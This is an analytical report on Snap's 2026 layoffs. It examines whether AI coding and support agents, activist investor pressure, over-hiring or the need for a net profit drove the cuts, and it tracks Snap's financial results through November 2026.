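Reports of Snap's share price differed mainly because they used prices from different times. The Next Web reported a jump of roughly 8% before the market opened and a fall of 31% for the year, which was correct as of the previous day's close. GeekWire used that day's closing price and put the fall for the year at about 25%. AllMind's *Stock Market Today, April 15* (2026) gave a rise of 7.68%, based on a closing price one cent lower.

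Investors had another reason to buy the shares that morning. In the same slides, Snap estimated first-quarter adjusted EBITDA at $233 million, up from its earlier forecast of $170 million to $190 million (*Snap Gains on Reorganization, Raised EBITDA Outlook, and AI-Driven Efficiency Push*, 2026). Analysts had expected about $187 million. The quarter had ended before the layoffs began, so the 7.9% rise in the shares doesn't show how much investors valued the job cuts.

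The shares had also risen by 16% over the two previous trading days, from $4.82 to $5.60. Some investors may have expected an announcement, but the prices alone can't show that. By 23 April the shares had fallen back to $5.57, slightly below their price before the announcement, but they recovered to $6.29 by 1 May.

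## What AI was doing at Snap, and what its figures measure

Snap reported in its April slides for investors that AI generated more than 65% of new code, a code review agent had found more than 7,500 bugs, and a support agent answered more than a million questions a month. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using other software.) These figures measure what AI produced. The slides did not include how many hours of human work AI replaced, which one would need to know to work out how many employees Snap could do without.

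### How Snap's engineers use AI

Engineers at Snap can assign tasks to Casper, the company's fleet of AI agents, by messaging it in the workplace chat service Slack. Casper writes the code and submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before merging it into the company's software. According to Snap's *Casper*, the same agents can query data, read A/B test results and manage project tasks, while humans make the decisions that need judgement.

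The agents also need to find the right code to change, which is hard in a codebase of millions of files spread over thousands of repositories. Snap's old search tool ran on a single machine, stopped working whenever it updated its index, and did not support agents. Snap's *Code Search* describes the replacement the company built for both agents and engineers.

AI's share of the code grew from about a quarter in September 2025 to over 65% in April 2026, when Spiegel discussed Snap's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on the podcast Cheeky Pint. Saral Jain, Snap's head of engineering, put the share at more than 90% in an undated CXOTalk interview, *Snap agentic AI software development at scale*. The interview probably took place after April, because Jain also gave a much higher count of bugs found.

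### What the 65% leaves out

Snap did not explain how it calculated the 65%. Companies often count lines of code, but some lines take much more work than others. An agent can write hundreds of lines of routine tests in a few minutes, while an engineer might spend two days tracking down a fault and then fix it by changing one line. Counting lines would attribute nearly all of that work to AI. It's also unclear how Snap counted code that AI drafted and an engineer rewrote.

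The figure covers only new code. *Snap CEO praises AI for writing two-thirds of the company's code* (Rogelberg, 2026) omits that qualification, but much of the code that runs Snapchat was presumably written before Snap had these tools.

A share of 65% was high for early 2026, though not unique. Encore's *State of AI native delivery 2026* (2026) quotes Google's claim that AI generates 75% of its new code, with engineers approving it. Encore, which sells development tools, also notes that the shares companies report have repeatedly differed from those outsiders measure. It cites DX, a company that tracks engineering productivity, which found that AI wrote 22% of merged code at 425 organisations in late 2025 and just over 27% in early 2026. A few months later, DX's *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks research readout* (2026) put the share at more than half. The jump is steep enough that DX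 may have changed its sample or method, but Snap's own share had also more than doubled in seven months.

### Why 65% of the code isn't 65% of the work

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. These numbers are illustrative, since Snap has not published its own. If AI writes 65% of the code, and that code would have taken 65% of the writing time, then AI takes over 7.8 hours of work. The engineer still has to describe each task to the AI and correct the results. If that takes a third as long as writing the code by hand, it takes 2.6 hours, which leaves a saving of 5.2. Reviewing the extra AI-written code, including colleagues', might add 2 hours. The net saving is then 3.2 hours, or 8% of the week.

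As a formula, the share of the week saved is

c × a × (1 − 1/s) − r

where c is the share of the week spent writing code, a is AI's share of that code, s is how many times faster the AI-written part gets done, and r is the added review time as a share of the week. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, even with the AI share fixed at 65%:

| Case | Hours spent writing code | Speed-up on AI's part | Added review | Net saving |
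| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example above | 12 | 3 times | 2 hours | 3.2 hours (8%) |
| Slower tools, more review | 12 | 2 times | 4 hours | About zero |
| More coding, faster tools, little review | 20 | 10 times | 1 hour | 10.7 hours (27%) |

If Snap cut 16% of its engineers and wanted the rest to do the same work in the same hours, it would need a net saving of 16%. In the 8% example, no speed-up would be enough, because even if the AI-written code took no time, the engineer would save 7.8 hours and spend 2 more on review, a net saving of 14.5%. But engineers who spend half their week coding, with fast tools and little extra review, would easily exceed 16%.

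If AI's share rises to the 90% that Jain reported and review time grows in proportion, the saving in the 8% example rises only to 11%.

The example might overstate the time AI saves, because AI probably wrote the easier code first, and 65% of the code may have accounted for well under 65% of the coding time. But it might understate the savings, because Casper also looks up data and reads test results, and a code share doesn't include the time saved on those tasks. I suspect the understatement has grown as agents have taken on more kinds of work, but Snap's figures aren't enough to tell.

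### What studies of coding tools have found

In the best-known controlled experiment, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published it in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

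The 19% figure is now a poor guide to what the tools can do. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor, while Snap's agents a year later could take a task and return a finished pull request. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is more likely to persist, and it's a good reason to be careful with any company's estimate based on asking its engineers how much time they save.

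METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the original study took about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took about 4% less. Both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. That probably removed some of the tasks on which AI helped most, so the true savings were likely larger.

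Those tools are about a year old. In the months after the experiment began, AI's share of merged code in DX's data rose from less than a quarter to more than half. DX also found that developers reported saving more time each quarter and merged more pull requests, and it cited recent causal research as further evidence that AI contributed to the increase. So AI was very likely saving Snap's engineers some time by April 2026. DX cautions that neither time saved nor the number of pull requests is enough on its own to measure whether teams create more value for customers.

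### Who checks the code

When agents write most of the code, engineers have to spend more of their time checking it. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues that the hard part of engineering has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. Google Cloud describes a team that received an AI-generated change too large for any one reviewer to grasp. Related changes got stuck waiting for each other's approval, and by the end of the week the main version of the software was broken. In DX's data, the average pull request grew from 42 to 72 lines, and DX warned that reviewers are more likely to approve large pull requests without reading them properly.

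In September, Spiegel (2026) told staff something similar about memos in *15 Years at Snap Inc*. He wrote that the time it takes to generate something had fallen to nearly zero, but that reading it took as much time and attention as before.

Snap has responded by having AI do some of the checking too. The 7,500 bugs were almost certainly found by CodePal, an AI reviewer that Snap built after finding that outside products did not fit its internal systems well enough. According to Snap's *CodePal*, the tool reviews 90% of pull requests, before a human does, and one of its goals is to reduce the review burden on colleagues. Jain told CXOTalk that it reviews a pull request within five to ten minutes.

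CodePal could save engineers a lot of time if it works as intended, but the number of bugs is weak evidence that it does. Snap did not say what period the 7,500 bugs covered, how many were serious, or how many reports were false alarms. The total is fewer than three bugs for each of the roughly 2,800 people in engineering roles, which would be impressive for a week but unremarkable for a year. Jain later spoke of tens of thousands of bugs, which might mean that CodePal had improved, or just that agents were producing more code with bugs in it.

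AI-written code may well contain more bugs. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents* (2026) discusses a CodeRabbit study of 470 open-source pull requests, which found about 1.7 times as many bugs in AI's code as in people's. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it benefits from that conclusion, and the study covers code from 2025 or earlier. To justify a smaller staff, Snap would need to show that engineers spend fewer hours reviewing each change and that no more bugs reach users than before.

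### Twice the changes, fewer defects

Snap announced its third-quarter results in November 2026. *Snap Inc Earnings* (2026), AlphaSense's summary of the earnings call, reports that Snap's engineering teams had more than doubled their merged pull requests in a year with the help of AI, while the defect rate per merge request fell by over 71%.

Taken at face value, these numbers are good. If merges exactly doubled and averaged 71% fewer defects, the total number of defects fell by about 42%. The total would have increased only if merges had risen to more than about three and a half times their earlier number. Snap also had fewer people by then. If its engineering staff was 16% smaller than a year earlier, the average engineer was merging about 2.4 times as many changes.

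But Snap could have improved both numbers just by splitting its work into smaller pull requests. There would be more of them, and each would have fewer defects because it contained less code. The summary doesn't give the size of the changes or Snap's definition of a defect, and people may not yet have found the bugs in the newest code.

A doubling in merges isn't rare among companies that use these tools heavily. Honeycomb (2026), which makes software for monitoring other software, went from about 30 merges on a peak weekday in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Its main codebase doubled in sixteen and a half months, while the previous doubling took nearly three years. Someone has to maintain the extra code, or at least supervise the agents that do, so maintenance may later take up some of the time saved on writing it.

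The November figures compare the third quarter of 2026 with the year before, so Snap did not have them when it decided on the layoffs. They can show at most that Snap's engineers kept shipping code afterwards.

### Whose support questions AI answered

The million questions a month most likely came from Snapchat users, though Snap did not say in the slides who asked them. In his September 2025 letter, Spiegel listed customer support separately from sales, where Snap was only piloting agents to help advertisers. The volume is also plausible for users. Snapchat had 956 million monthly users in the first quarter of 2026, so a million questions is about one for every 950 users. Snap's own employees would each have had to ask about 190 a month. Advertisers may have asked some of the questions, but probably not most of them.

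At ten minutes each, answering a million questions a month by hand would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 1,000 full-time workers. Snap is very unlikely to have had that many employees in support, because only about 2,400 of its full-time employees worked outside engineering, including everyone in sales and administration. Without the agent, contractors would presumably have answered some of the questions, and many users would have received no personal answer.

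The timing also makes support automation a weak explanation for the April cuts. Automation had already reached 67% of customer support inquiries by September 2025, when Snap was still adding staff. That share may have risen by April, but Snap did not update the figure in the slides, and a count of questions answered can rise simply because more people ask. Better measures would be how many questions the agent resolved without human help and how many hours support staff worked before and after.

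In November, Snap gave more useful figures on advertiser support. AI search resolved over 92% of sessions in the advertiser help centre, and support cases fell by 35%, according to AlphaSense. The fall in cases matters more for staffing, since a person presumably has to handle each case. If most of the sessions that AI resolved would otherwise have become cases, cases should have fallen by much more than 35%. Many of those advertisers would probably have found the answer on a help page anyway, or given up. The remaining cases are also likely to be harder, so the work probably fell by less than 35%.

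### What the squads achieved

Snap made its most direct argument for needing fewer people in the slides, where it claimed that AI lets small teams do work that "once required much larger organizations". It cited rapid progress on Snapchat+ and Snap Lite as evidence, and Spiegel added the advertising platform in his staff note. Neither document includes the number of people on these projects or an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

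A small team launched Snapchat+ before coding agents were available, and the subscription's more recent growth has several causes. In its first-quarter 2026 letter, Snap credited the faster growth in non-advertising revenue partly to the charge for storing old photos and videos. By November, Snap had more than 30 million subscribers across its paid plans. In *Snap has more than 30 million paid subscribers*, Bell (2026) noted that heavy users seemed willing to pay for AI-powered effects. So AI was helping Snap sell subscriptions, which is different from helping fewer engineers build them.

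The same distinction applies to advertising, where Snap published much better evidence. It began using a large language model to work out what users might want to buy, which raised purchases in one type of campaign by more than 2%. Another model, which finds similar products using images as well as text, raised purchases from product ads by a further high-single-digit percentage. Nearly 70% of advertising spending went through at least one of Snap's AI automation tools. The advertising product improved, although advertising revenue grew by only 3% that quarter. Snap attributed the improvements to better AI models and automation, and did not mention squads in its letter.

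Snap disclosed the least about Snap Lite. It is probably related to the cheaper infrastructure that Snap began testing in 2025, but Snap published no figure for the savings. Infrastructure costs rose 7% in the first quarter, slightly faster than the 5% growth in daily users. Snap left its forecast for the year unchanged in April, so any savings were either small or already in the forecast.

### The "jobs to be done" framework

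Snap told investors that it was reorganising around "jobs to be done", a product design term for the tasks that customers want a product to perform. Snap applied the term to its own staff, saying it would identify the most critical work and assign it to a combination of small, focused teams and AI agents.

This approach starts from the work rather than existing departments, so a job could disappear for two reasons. An agent might have taken over enough of the work for a smaller team to do the rest, or Snap might have decided the work was no longer worth doing. Snap did not say how many of the 1,000 people lost their jobs for each reason.

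## Spring 2026: the dispute over why the jobs were cut

Snap told investors that AI let small teams do more, but others saw different reasons for the layoffs. Entrepreneur's *Snap Is Cutting 1,000 Jobs After an Activist Investor Said It ‘Over-Hired’* suggested that Spiegel had done what the activist investor, Irenic, told him to do. Irenic had argued that Snap employed too many people. In its own documents, Snap also stressed that it wanted to reach positive net income while paying for the launch of Specs.

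More than one of these explanations can be true. The Next Web used three of them in a single article, describing AI as Spiegel's justification, Irenic's campaign as an influence, and the cuts as "all but inevitable" given Snap's finances. But each explanation leads one to expect different things:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
| --- | --- |
| AI let smaller teams do the work | Snap keeps its products going with fewer people, and cuts most where AI does most |
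| Irenic forced the cuts | Snap had no such plan before 31 March, and gives way on other demands too |
| Snap had over-hired | The cuts mainly reverse recent hiring, and would make sense without AI |
| Snap needed a net profit while paying for Specs | The savings are about as large as the loss, include stock pay and spare the glasses |

### What Snap put in writing

The part of Snap's Form 8-K that states the purpose of the cuts mentions "operational efficiencies" and net income but not AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies to describe the facts and circumstances that led to such a plan, so Snap could easily have mentioned AI there if it was the main reason. The omission is only weak evidence that AI was not the main reason, because these descriptions are usually short and "operational efficiencies" could include savings from AI.

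Snap formally filed that passage but furnished the staff note and the slides. If a filed statement is false or misleading, investors who relied on it and lost money can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. To avoid liability, the company must show that it acted in good faith and did not know the statement was wrong. That rule does not cover furnished documents, although the general ban on securities fraud still does. Snap therefore faced less legal risk if the claims about AI in its furnished documents were wrong. But companies routinely furnish material of this kind, and investors rarely sue under the stricter rule, so Snap's choice doesn't suggest that it doubted those claims.

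In his note to staff, Spiegel gave the reasons for the cuts: the "crucible moment", the review of priorities and the path to net income. In the next paragraph he called the changes "necessary to realize Snap's long-term potential" and wrote, in the same sentence, that AI enabled Snap's teams to do less repetitive work and move faster. AI was his reason for thinking that the remaining staff could manage, and he did not write that it had taken over the jobs of the people who were leaving.

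Some headlines went further, including Ragan's *Snap Inc. CEO chalks up layoffs to AI advances*. Ragan, which covers corporate communications, also criticised the note as abstract because it described Snap's general direction but gave employees little detail about how their daily work would change. Those details would also have helped outsiders judge how much of the work AI could do.

AI was most prominent in the slides. One slide puts the layoffs and the $500 million under the heading "Organizational Impact", beside the heading "AI-Driven Transformation". The layout suggests that one led to the other, but Snap does not state this on the slide. The legal notice at the front lists "our use of AI" among the subjects on which Snap's statements might turn out to be wrong. The equivalent list in Snap's *Form 10-K* for 2025 does not mention AI. Companies adapt these lists to each document, so the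 difference probably reflects ordinary caution about a subject that had become more important to investors.

Three weeks later, in its investor letter of 6 May, Snap no longer used AI to explain the layoffs. It wrote that it had acted to become a "faster, more focused, and more efficient company" and to reach positive net income. The letter discusses AI at length, but in relation to advertising and Lenses.

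### Could AI make up for 16% of the staff?

For 16% fewer people to do the same work, each has to do 19% more. As the previous section explained, Snap's figures on AI-written code can't show whether its engineers had become that much more productive.

A better argument for the AI explanation is that neither the note nor the slides in April 2026 named a product that Snap would close. In 2022, Snap cut projects as well as jobs. Fortune (2022) reported that any project that did not help to increase users, sales or AR would lose some or all of its funding. If Snap intended to keep everything running in 2026 with about 842 fewer full-time employees, it must have expected the remaining staff to get more done, or believed that some of the work was unnecessary.

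Snap's hiring fits the AI explanation less well. A company that expects to need fewer people would normally stop hiring first, because leaving a job unfilled requires no severance pay. Snap still had more than 300 open roles on the day it announced the layoffs, and its guidance until then had allowed for a large rise in operating costs. Snap may, however, have changed its plans quickly. AI's share of new code more than doubled between September and April, so a hiring plan from the autumn could have looked out of date by spring.

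The partial breakdown of the layoffs doesn't settle why the jobs were cut either. Comparing the cuts in each team with the time AI had saved there would help, but Snap published neither figure.

LeadDev's *Snap slashes 1,000 jobs in AI-driven efficiency push* (2026) quoted Michael O'Grady of the research firm Forrester, who expected AI to "augment" most of the jobs it influenced rather than displace them. His forecast was general, not specific to Snap. Even if AI only augments jobs, a company can still cut some of them. If AI helps each of five engineers do 25% more, four of them can do the work of five, so the company needs one fewer.

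### Did Irenic force Snap's hand?

The main evidence that Irenic influenced the layoffs is their size and timing. Irenic asked for 1,000 job cuts, and fifteen days later Snap announced layoffs affecting about 1,000 people. Snap also did not wait for its results on 6 May, when it would have had to talk to investors anyway.

Fifteen days is very little time to plan layoffs in several countries. Snap had to choose whom to lay off, arrange severance, estimate the charges and work out new guidance for the year. Spiegel wrote that the review had taken "several months". He had an obvious reason to say so, but the amount of preparation makes it believable. Irenic may have spoken to Snap privately before publishing its letter, as activist investors often do, but Irenic mentioned no such talks in it. It wrote that it had "combed through every transcript", which sounds like research from outside the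 company.

Snap also had an ordinary reason not to wait until May. With savings of $500 million a year, a three-week delay would have cost it nearly $30 million. Snap had also announced its 2022 layoffs in the middle of a quarter.

The best test of Irenic's influence is how Snap responded to its other demands. Snap lowered its forecast for stock pay, but the April documents contain no share-price targets for employees' awards. It did not offer Class A shareholders votes. It bought back $350 million of shares in the first quarter, which ended on the day Irenic published its letter, and had approval for only $400 million more, far short of the $5.8 billion Irenic wanted. Above all, Snap kept Specs, its glasses business. Irenic had called shutting down Specs "a start but not enough" in the presentation reproduced by Hedge Fund Alpha, so it wanted the job cuts in addition to the closure.

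Snap accepted the proposals that fitted its own plans and rejected those that Spiegel had reason to dislike, as one would expect of a chief executive whom Irenic could not outvote. This counts against the idea that Irenic forced the layoffs, but Irenic could still have affected their size or timing. If the review had produced a range of options, a public demand for 1,000 cuts, followed by a 14.4% rise in the share price, would have made larger cuts more attractive.

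Ross Sandler of Barclays asked Spiegel about Irenic's proposals on the first-quarter earnings call. According to Snap's transcript, Spiegel thanked shareholders for their input and said that Snap had taken "strong actions already" to improve discipline and profitability and would keep investing in its long-term opportunity. In his answer, he did not mention AI or say whether Irenic had influenced those actions. None of the other seven analysts asked about Irenic, and no analyst asked whether AI had made the layoffs possible.

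### How much of the cut could over-hiring explain?

Snap's headcount grew by 461 between September 2024 and the end of 2025. Subtracting the 842 jobs cut from the year-end total leaves about 4,400 full-time employees, roughly 380 fewer than in September 2024. On this measure, recent over-hiring could account for at most a little over half of the cut.

Irenic's complaint looks stronger over a longer period. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks job cuts, counted around 2,000 layoffs at Snap between 2022 and 2025. Yet Snap's headcount at the end of 2025 was only about 840 to 1,140 below its 2022 peak. If those counts are right, Snap hired roughly 860 to 1,160 more people in that time than left for reasons other than layoffs.

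Headcount alone doesn't show that the new hires were unnecessary, though. In April, Spiegel wrote about choosing priorities and did not say that Snap had hired too many people.

Over-hiring is also hard to separate from AI, because the number of employees a company needs depends on the tools they have. A team of ten might have been a sensible size in September 2025 and too large by April 2026. Irenic could call that over-hiring, while Snap could attribute the same surplus to progress in AI.

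### The need for a net profit, and the decision to keep Specs

Snap had a net loss of about $410 million over the four quarters to March 2026. It promised savings of more than $500 million a year, about enough to turn that loss into a profit. The actual effect would be smaller, because part of the $500 million was spending that Snap had planned but not yet begun.

Spiegel said the $500 million would come from the layoffs and from wider efforts to reduce operating costs and stock-based compensation, according to Reuters' *Snap to cut 1,000 jobs after activist pressure, bets on AI efficiency* (2026). The plan to reduce stock pay also suggests that Snap cared about more than adjusted EBITDA. That measure excludes stock pay, so Snap would otherwise have had much less reason to cut it.

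By spring, Snap also had little left to gain from its main alternative, raising its gross margin to 60%. Snap told investors in February that the margin was already 59% in the fourth quarter. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 57%, and Snap lost $89 million. A 60% margin would have reduced that loss by only about $50 million. The first quarter is usually weak for advertising, so these figures overstate the problem for a full year, but they help explain why Snap cut its payroll.

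Snap had never had a profitable year, so a loss alone can't explain why it made these cuts in April 2026. In February it was aiming for net income only "over the medium term". By mid-April its share price had fallen by about 31% for the year and its $400 million deal with Perplexity had ended. Snap would not tell Reuters whether its first-quarter estimate included any money from Perplexity. In the May letter, just before discussing the layoffs, Snap acknowledged that investors were increasingly concerned with how soon its progress would produce real earnings. This was the closest Snap came to saying that investors had influenced the decision, and it referred to investors in general, not to Irenic.

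Snap's need for profit explains why it had to save money, but not why so much of the savings came from staff cuts. Irenic estimated that Snap's glasses business, Specs, used about $500 million of cash a year, roughly what Snap expected to save. If that estimate was close, shutting the business down could eventually have saved a similar amount. Spiegel, who had worked on the glasses for about 12 years and was months from launching them to consumers, kept funding them. That decision was part of the reason for cutting jobs elsewhere, though he did not put it that way in his note.

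Some analysts doubted that the savings would solve Snap's underlying problem. Russ Mould of the investment platform AJ Bell told Reuters that cutting costs might satisfy an activist investor for a while, but it was "still unclear" whether Snap had a business it could defend and turn into profits. The advisory firm Madison and Wall did not expect Snap to stop underperforming its rivals. Both concerns would remain even if Snap were right that AI could do the work, because its advertising growth could still be too low.

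### AI as the means and AI as the reason

If AI lets each employee do 19% more, Snap can keep 5,261 people and get the work of about 6,260, or keep about 4,400 and get the same work as before. AI doesn't determine which option Snap chooses. Snap had plenty of uses for the extra work, since it had glasses to launch and its advertising business was growing by 3%. In September, Spiegel had talked about using the time AI saved for "higher-value work", but by April Snap was using much of the gain to cut costs. The most convincing reason for the change is that Snap needed a net profit.

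Alan Cohen, a data analyst at the currency company RationalFX, made a harsher argument to LeadDev. He said that when the financial need comes before the technical ability, AI looks "more like cover than cause". (Cohen thought the truth was "somewhere in the middle". LeadDev also reported him as noting that investors led by Irenic wanted $500 million in savings. In Irenic's letter, that figure is the yearly cost of Specs.)

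The order of events doesn't prove his point, because a company might want to cut costs for years but be able to do so only once the tools are good enough. In that case, AI would explain the timing. The bigger problem for Snap is that it made large cuts in 2022 and 2024 without waiting for AI. It probably would have made some cuts in 2026 without AI too, though it might have had to cut fewer people or close some products.

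Large layoffs seem much less likely without the pressure for profit, because Snap had kept hiring through 2025 while AI wrote more and more of its code. Snap would probably still have cut jobs without Irenic, since it needed the savings and says it had been reviewing its work for months. But it might have announced the cuts later, or cut a number of jobs other than 1,000.

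## May to December 2026: what followed at Snap

Snap made a net profit of $56 million in the third quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the layoffs, compared with a loss of $104 million a year earlier. Without the savings it promised in April, Snap would probably have made another loss, but most of the improvement came from higher revenue, especially from subscriptions. By late November, its shares were cheaper than on the day before it announced the cuts.

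### Results against the April targets

In August, Snap (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $1.599 billion, up 19% from a year earlier, and adjusted EBITDA of $250 million. In May, it had forecast at most $1.55 billion in revenue and $200 million in adjusted EBITDA. Its net loss was $164 million, or about $35 million without the $128.5 million restructuring charge.

In the third quarter, revenue rose 14% to $1.72 billion and adjusted EBITDA rose from $182 million to $383 million. Telecompaper's *Snap moves to net profit in Q3* (2026) said the profit came earlier than expected and linked it to the restructuring.

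| | April target | Latest result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time employees | Cut by about 16% | Down 12% from March to June |
| Restructuring charge | $95–130 million | $128.5 million, with little more to come |
| Adjusted operating expenses, 2026 | About $2.75 billion | Roughly $2.0 billion in nine months |
| Stock-based compensation, 2026 | About $1.05 billion | $487 million in six months, excluding the restructuring |
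| Infrastructure, 2026 | $1.6–1.65 billion | Forecast of $1.65–1.66 billion |
| Gross margin, 2026 | At least 60% | 57%, 58% and 62% in the first three quarters |

Snap's adjusted operating expenses, partly estimated from revenue, the cost of delivering the service and adjusted EBITDA, were about $693 million in the second quarter and $683 million in the third, compared with $633 million in the first. They were therefore higher after the layoffs than before, as Snap's April guidance had implied they would be.

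By August Snap had a new chief financial officer, Doug Hott. He kept the April forecasts for adjusted operating expenses and stock pay but raised the infrastructure forecast, because Snap wanted to spend more on computing for AI and machine learning. Snap narrowed that forecast in November, but its midpoint was still about $30 million higher than in April, so a small part of what Snap saved on staff went to computing.

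### Who had left by June

Snap had 5,381 full-time employees at the end of March and 4,723 at the end of June, according to PPC Land's *Snap ad prices gain 10% as advertising revenue rises just 9%* (2026). That drop of 658 is smaller than 16% of the March figure, which would be 861. Snap had warned that layoffs in some countries could continue into the third quarter or beyond, which probably explains much of the gap. New hires may also explain some of it.

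The March figure also shows that Snap added 120 full-time employees in the three months before the layoffs. Some of them may have joined through acquisitions, on which Snap spent about $39 million in cash that quarter. Even so, Snap's headcount was growing during at least part of the "several months" in which Spiegel said the company was reviewing its work. This makes it less likely that he had decided on a much smaller workforce by the start of the year.

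In June, Snap also spun off its generative AI team as a company called Dotmo. The headcount drop of 658 may therefore include people who moved to Dotmo before the end of the month and were not laid off.

The restructuring charge gives a rough idea of which departments lost the most people. It consisted of $74.4 million in severance and related costs, $26.5 million in stock pay and $27.6 million in other costs, mainly for ending leases. PPC Land reports how Snap divided it:

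| Department | Charge | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development | $48.5 million | 38% |
| General and administrative | $42.0 million | 33% |
| Sales and marketing | $29.4 million | 23% |
| Delivering the service | $8.6 million | 7% |

More than half of Snap's employees worked in engineering roles, so research and development's 38% share of the charge is low. Even if none of the lease costs fell on research and development, its share of the remaining charge would be only 48%. Engineers also tend to earn more than average, which would raise their share of the severance. The accounting categories don't match job types exactly, but the charge suggests that Snap did not cut engineers more heavily than other staff. This is some evidence against the idea that Snap cut most where AI did the most work, since its strongest claims about AI concerned writing code.

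The four months of severance for laid-off US staff ended in mid-August. The June headcount can't show how many of them had found new jobs by then, or whether Snap has since begun to rehire, as it did after the 2024 layoffs.

### Would Snap have made a profit without the cuts?

Savings of $500 million a year come to $125 million a quarter. If Snap had spent that much more in the third quarter, its $56 million profit would have been a loss of about $69 million.

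This calculation assumes that Snap was already saving at the full promised rate. It also assumes that every dollar saved added a dollar to net income, which is reasonable because Snap pays very little income tax. But if the $500 million doesn't include stock pay, the effect on net income was larger.

Another assumption, which is harder to check, is that the layoffs did not reduce Snap's revenue. Large brands often buy advertising through sales teams, and Snap's brand advertising declined in the third quarter. Snap blamed its customers' budgets. If cuts to sales staff contributed to the decline, the layoffs added less to profit than calculated.

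Snap needed only about $224 million of annualized savings, or 45% of what it promised, to turn a loss into the $56 million profit. In August, Hott expected the savings on personnel to appear more fully from the third quarter, according to Statementdog's transcript of the earnings call, *Snap Inc (SNAP) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Snap's adjusted costs for the third quarter were about $1.34 billion, well below the $1.39 billion to $1.40 billion that its guidance implied.

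The answer also depends on what Snap would have done instead, because the $500 million includes open roles. If Snap had simply frozen hiring and kept its staff, the cuts would have saved less. At the earlier rough estimate of $353,000 a year per employee in pay and stock, the results would be:

| What the comparison counts | Saving per quarter | Third-quarter result without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
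| The full $500 million a year | $125 million | −$69 million |
| 861 full-time employees, 16% of the March total | $76 million | −$20 million |
| The drop of 658 by the end of June | $58 million | −$2 million |

A hiring freeze without layoffs might have brought Snap to about break-even in the third quarter, but the estimate is too close to zero to tell whether Snap would have made a profit or a loss. Its original plan would very likely have produced a loss.

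### What changed from a year earlier

A comparison with the third quarter of 2025 makes the layoffs look less important. The 2025 revenue figure comes from Snap's *Third quarter revenue increased 10% year-over-year to $1,507 million* (2025). The two cost lines are estimates based on rounded gross margins and could each be off by about $10 million.

| $ million | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
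| Revenue | 1,507 | 1,720 | +213 |
| Cost of delivering the service | 678 | 654 | −24 |
| Adjusted operating expenses | 647 | 683 | +36 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 182 | 383 | +201 |

AlphaSense reports that total adjusted costs rose by only 1%, but this was because Snap spent less on delivering the service. Its adjusted operating expenses, which include most of the payroll, rose by about 6%. The largest contributor to the better gross margin in the second quarter was a fall in payments to content and developer partners, from $152 million to $115 million. In September 2025, before the layoffs, Spiegel had proposed changing how Snap shared revenue with creators and publishers.

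Advertising revenue grew by 4% and other revenue, mostly from subscriptions, grew by 84%. Those rates imply that other revenue accounted for about $160 million of the $213 million increase in revenue. That equals the improvement in net income, although subscriptions also have costs, such as app store fees.

The two comparisons are compatible because revenue growth brought in the extra money, and the cuts stopped Snap from spending more of it on a larger staff. Hott made a similar point about the second quarter, when revenue grew by 19% and adjusted costs by 4%. He said this result "comes a lot from the restructuring".

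The promised savings in stock pay are harder to see. The costs excluded from adjusted EBITDA, the largest of which is stock pay, totalled about $327 million in the third quarter, up from $286 million a year earlier. Snap's forecast of $1.05 billion in stock pay for 2026 allows for about $280 million a quarter in the second half, compared with $237 million in the second quarter. Snap cut stock pay relative to its earlier plan, but the total may still have been growing.

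### How much work did AI take over?

On the August call, Spiegel credited AI with helping a "smaller, more focused team" get more done. Code commits per engineer had risen by 75% in a year, and major reliability problems had fallen by 57%. If those figures are right, Snap's engineers were not struggling to keep the app running after the layoffs.

He also estimated that Snap's AI code reviewer had saved 30,000 hours of review time. An engineer works roughly 500 hours in a quarter, so this equalled the work of about 60 people if all of the saving came in the second quarter, or about 15 if it built up over a year. AI speeds up other tasks too, so the total saving was probably much larger, but code review alone could have replaced only a small part of the jobs Snap cut.

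### The outlook for the full year

Snap had also made a profit in the last quarter of 2025, before any of the layoffs. Earnings Whispers' *Snap Beats* (2026) lists earnings of $0.03 per share for that quarter, which works out to a net profit of about $45 million. But advertising is strongest in the fourth quarter because of the holiday season, so a profit in the third quarter is a better sign.

Snap lost $253 million in the first half of 2026, and after the third quarter its loss for the year was about $197 million. It forecast adjusted EBITDA of $490 million to $525 million for the fourth quarter. If the costs that this measure excludes stay at their third-quarter level, fourth-quarter net income would be $163 million to $198 million, and Snap would end the year between a $34 million loss and a tiny profit. The restructuring charge may therefore keep Snap from having its first profitable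 year in 2026. Legal costs could also change the result, because Snap had trials scheduled from October over harm to young users.

The same forecast suggests that Snap's costs will soon grow faster. It implies adjusted costs of about $1.46 billion in the fourth quarter, about $120 million more than in the third and around 7% more than a year earlier. Some costs rise with revenue, and Snap was also preparing to sell its Specs glasses to consumers.

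### Spiegel's September letter

On 8 September, Spiegel told staff that the business was much stronger than some people might think given the share price. He pointed to analysts' estimates that Snap would make its first full-year net profit in 2027. He did not mention the April layoffs. He attributed the improving finances to revenue growing faster than costs, and presented AI mainly as a way to understand what users want and sell more advertising.

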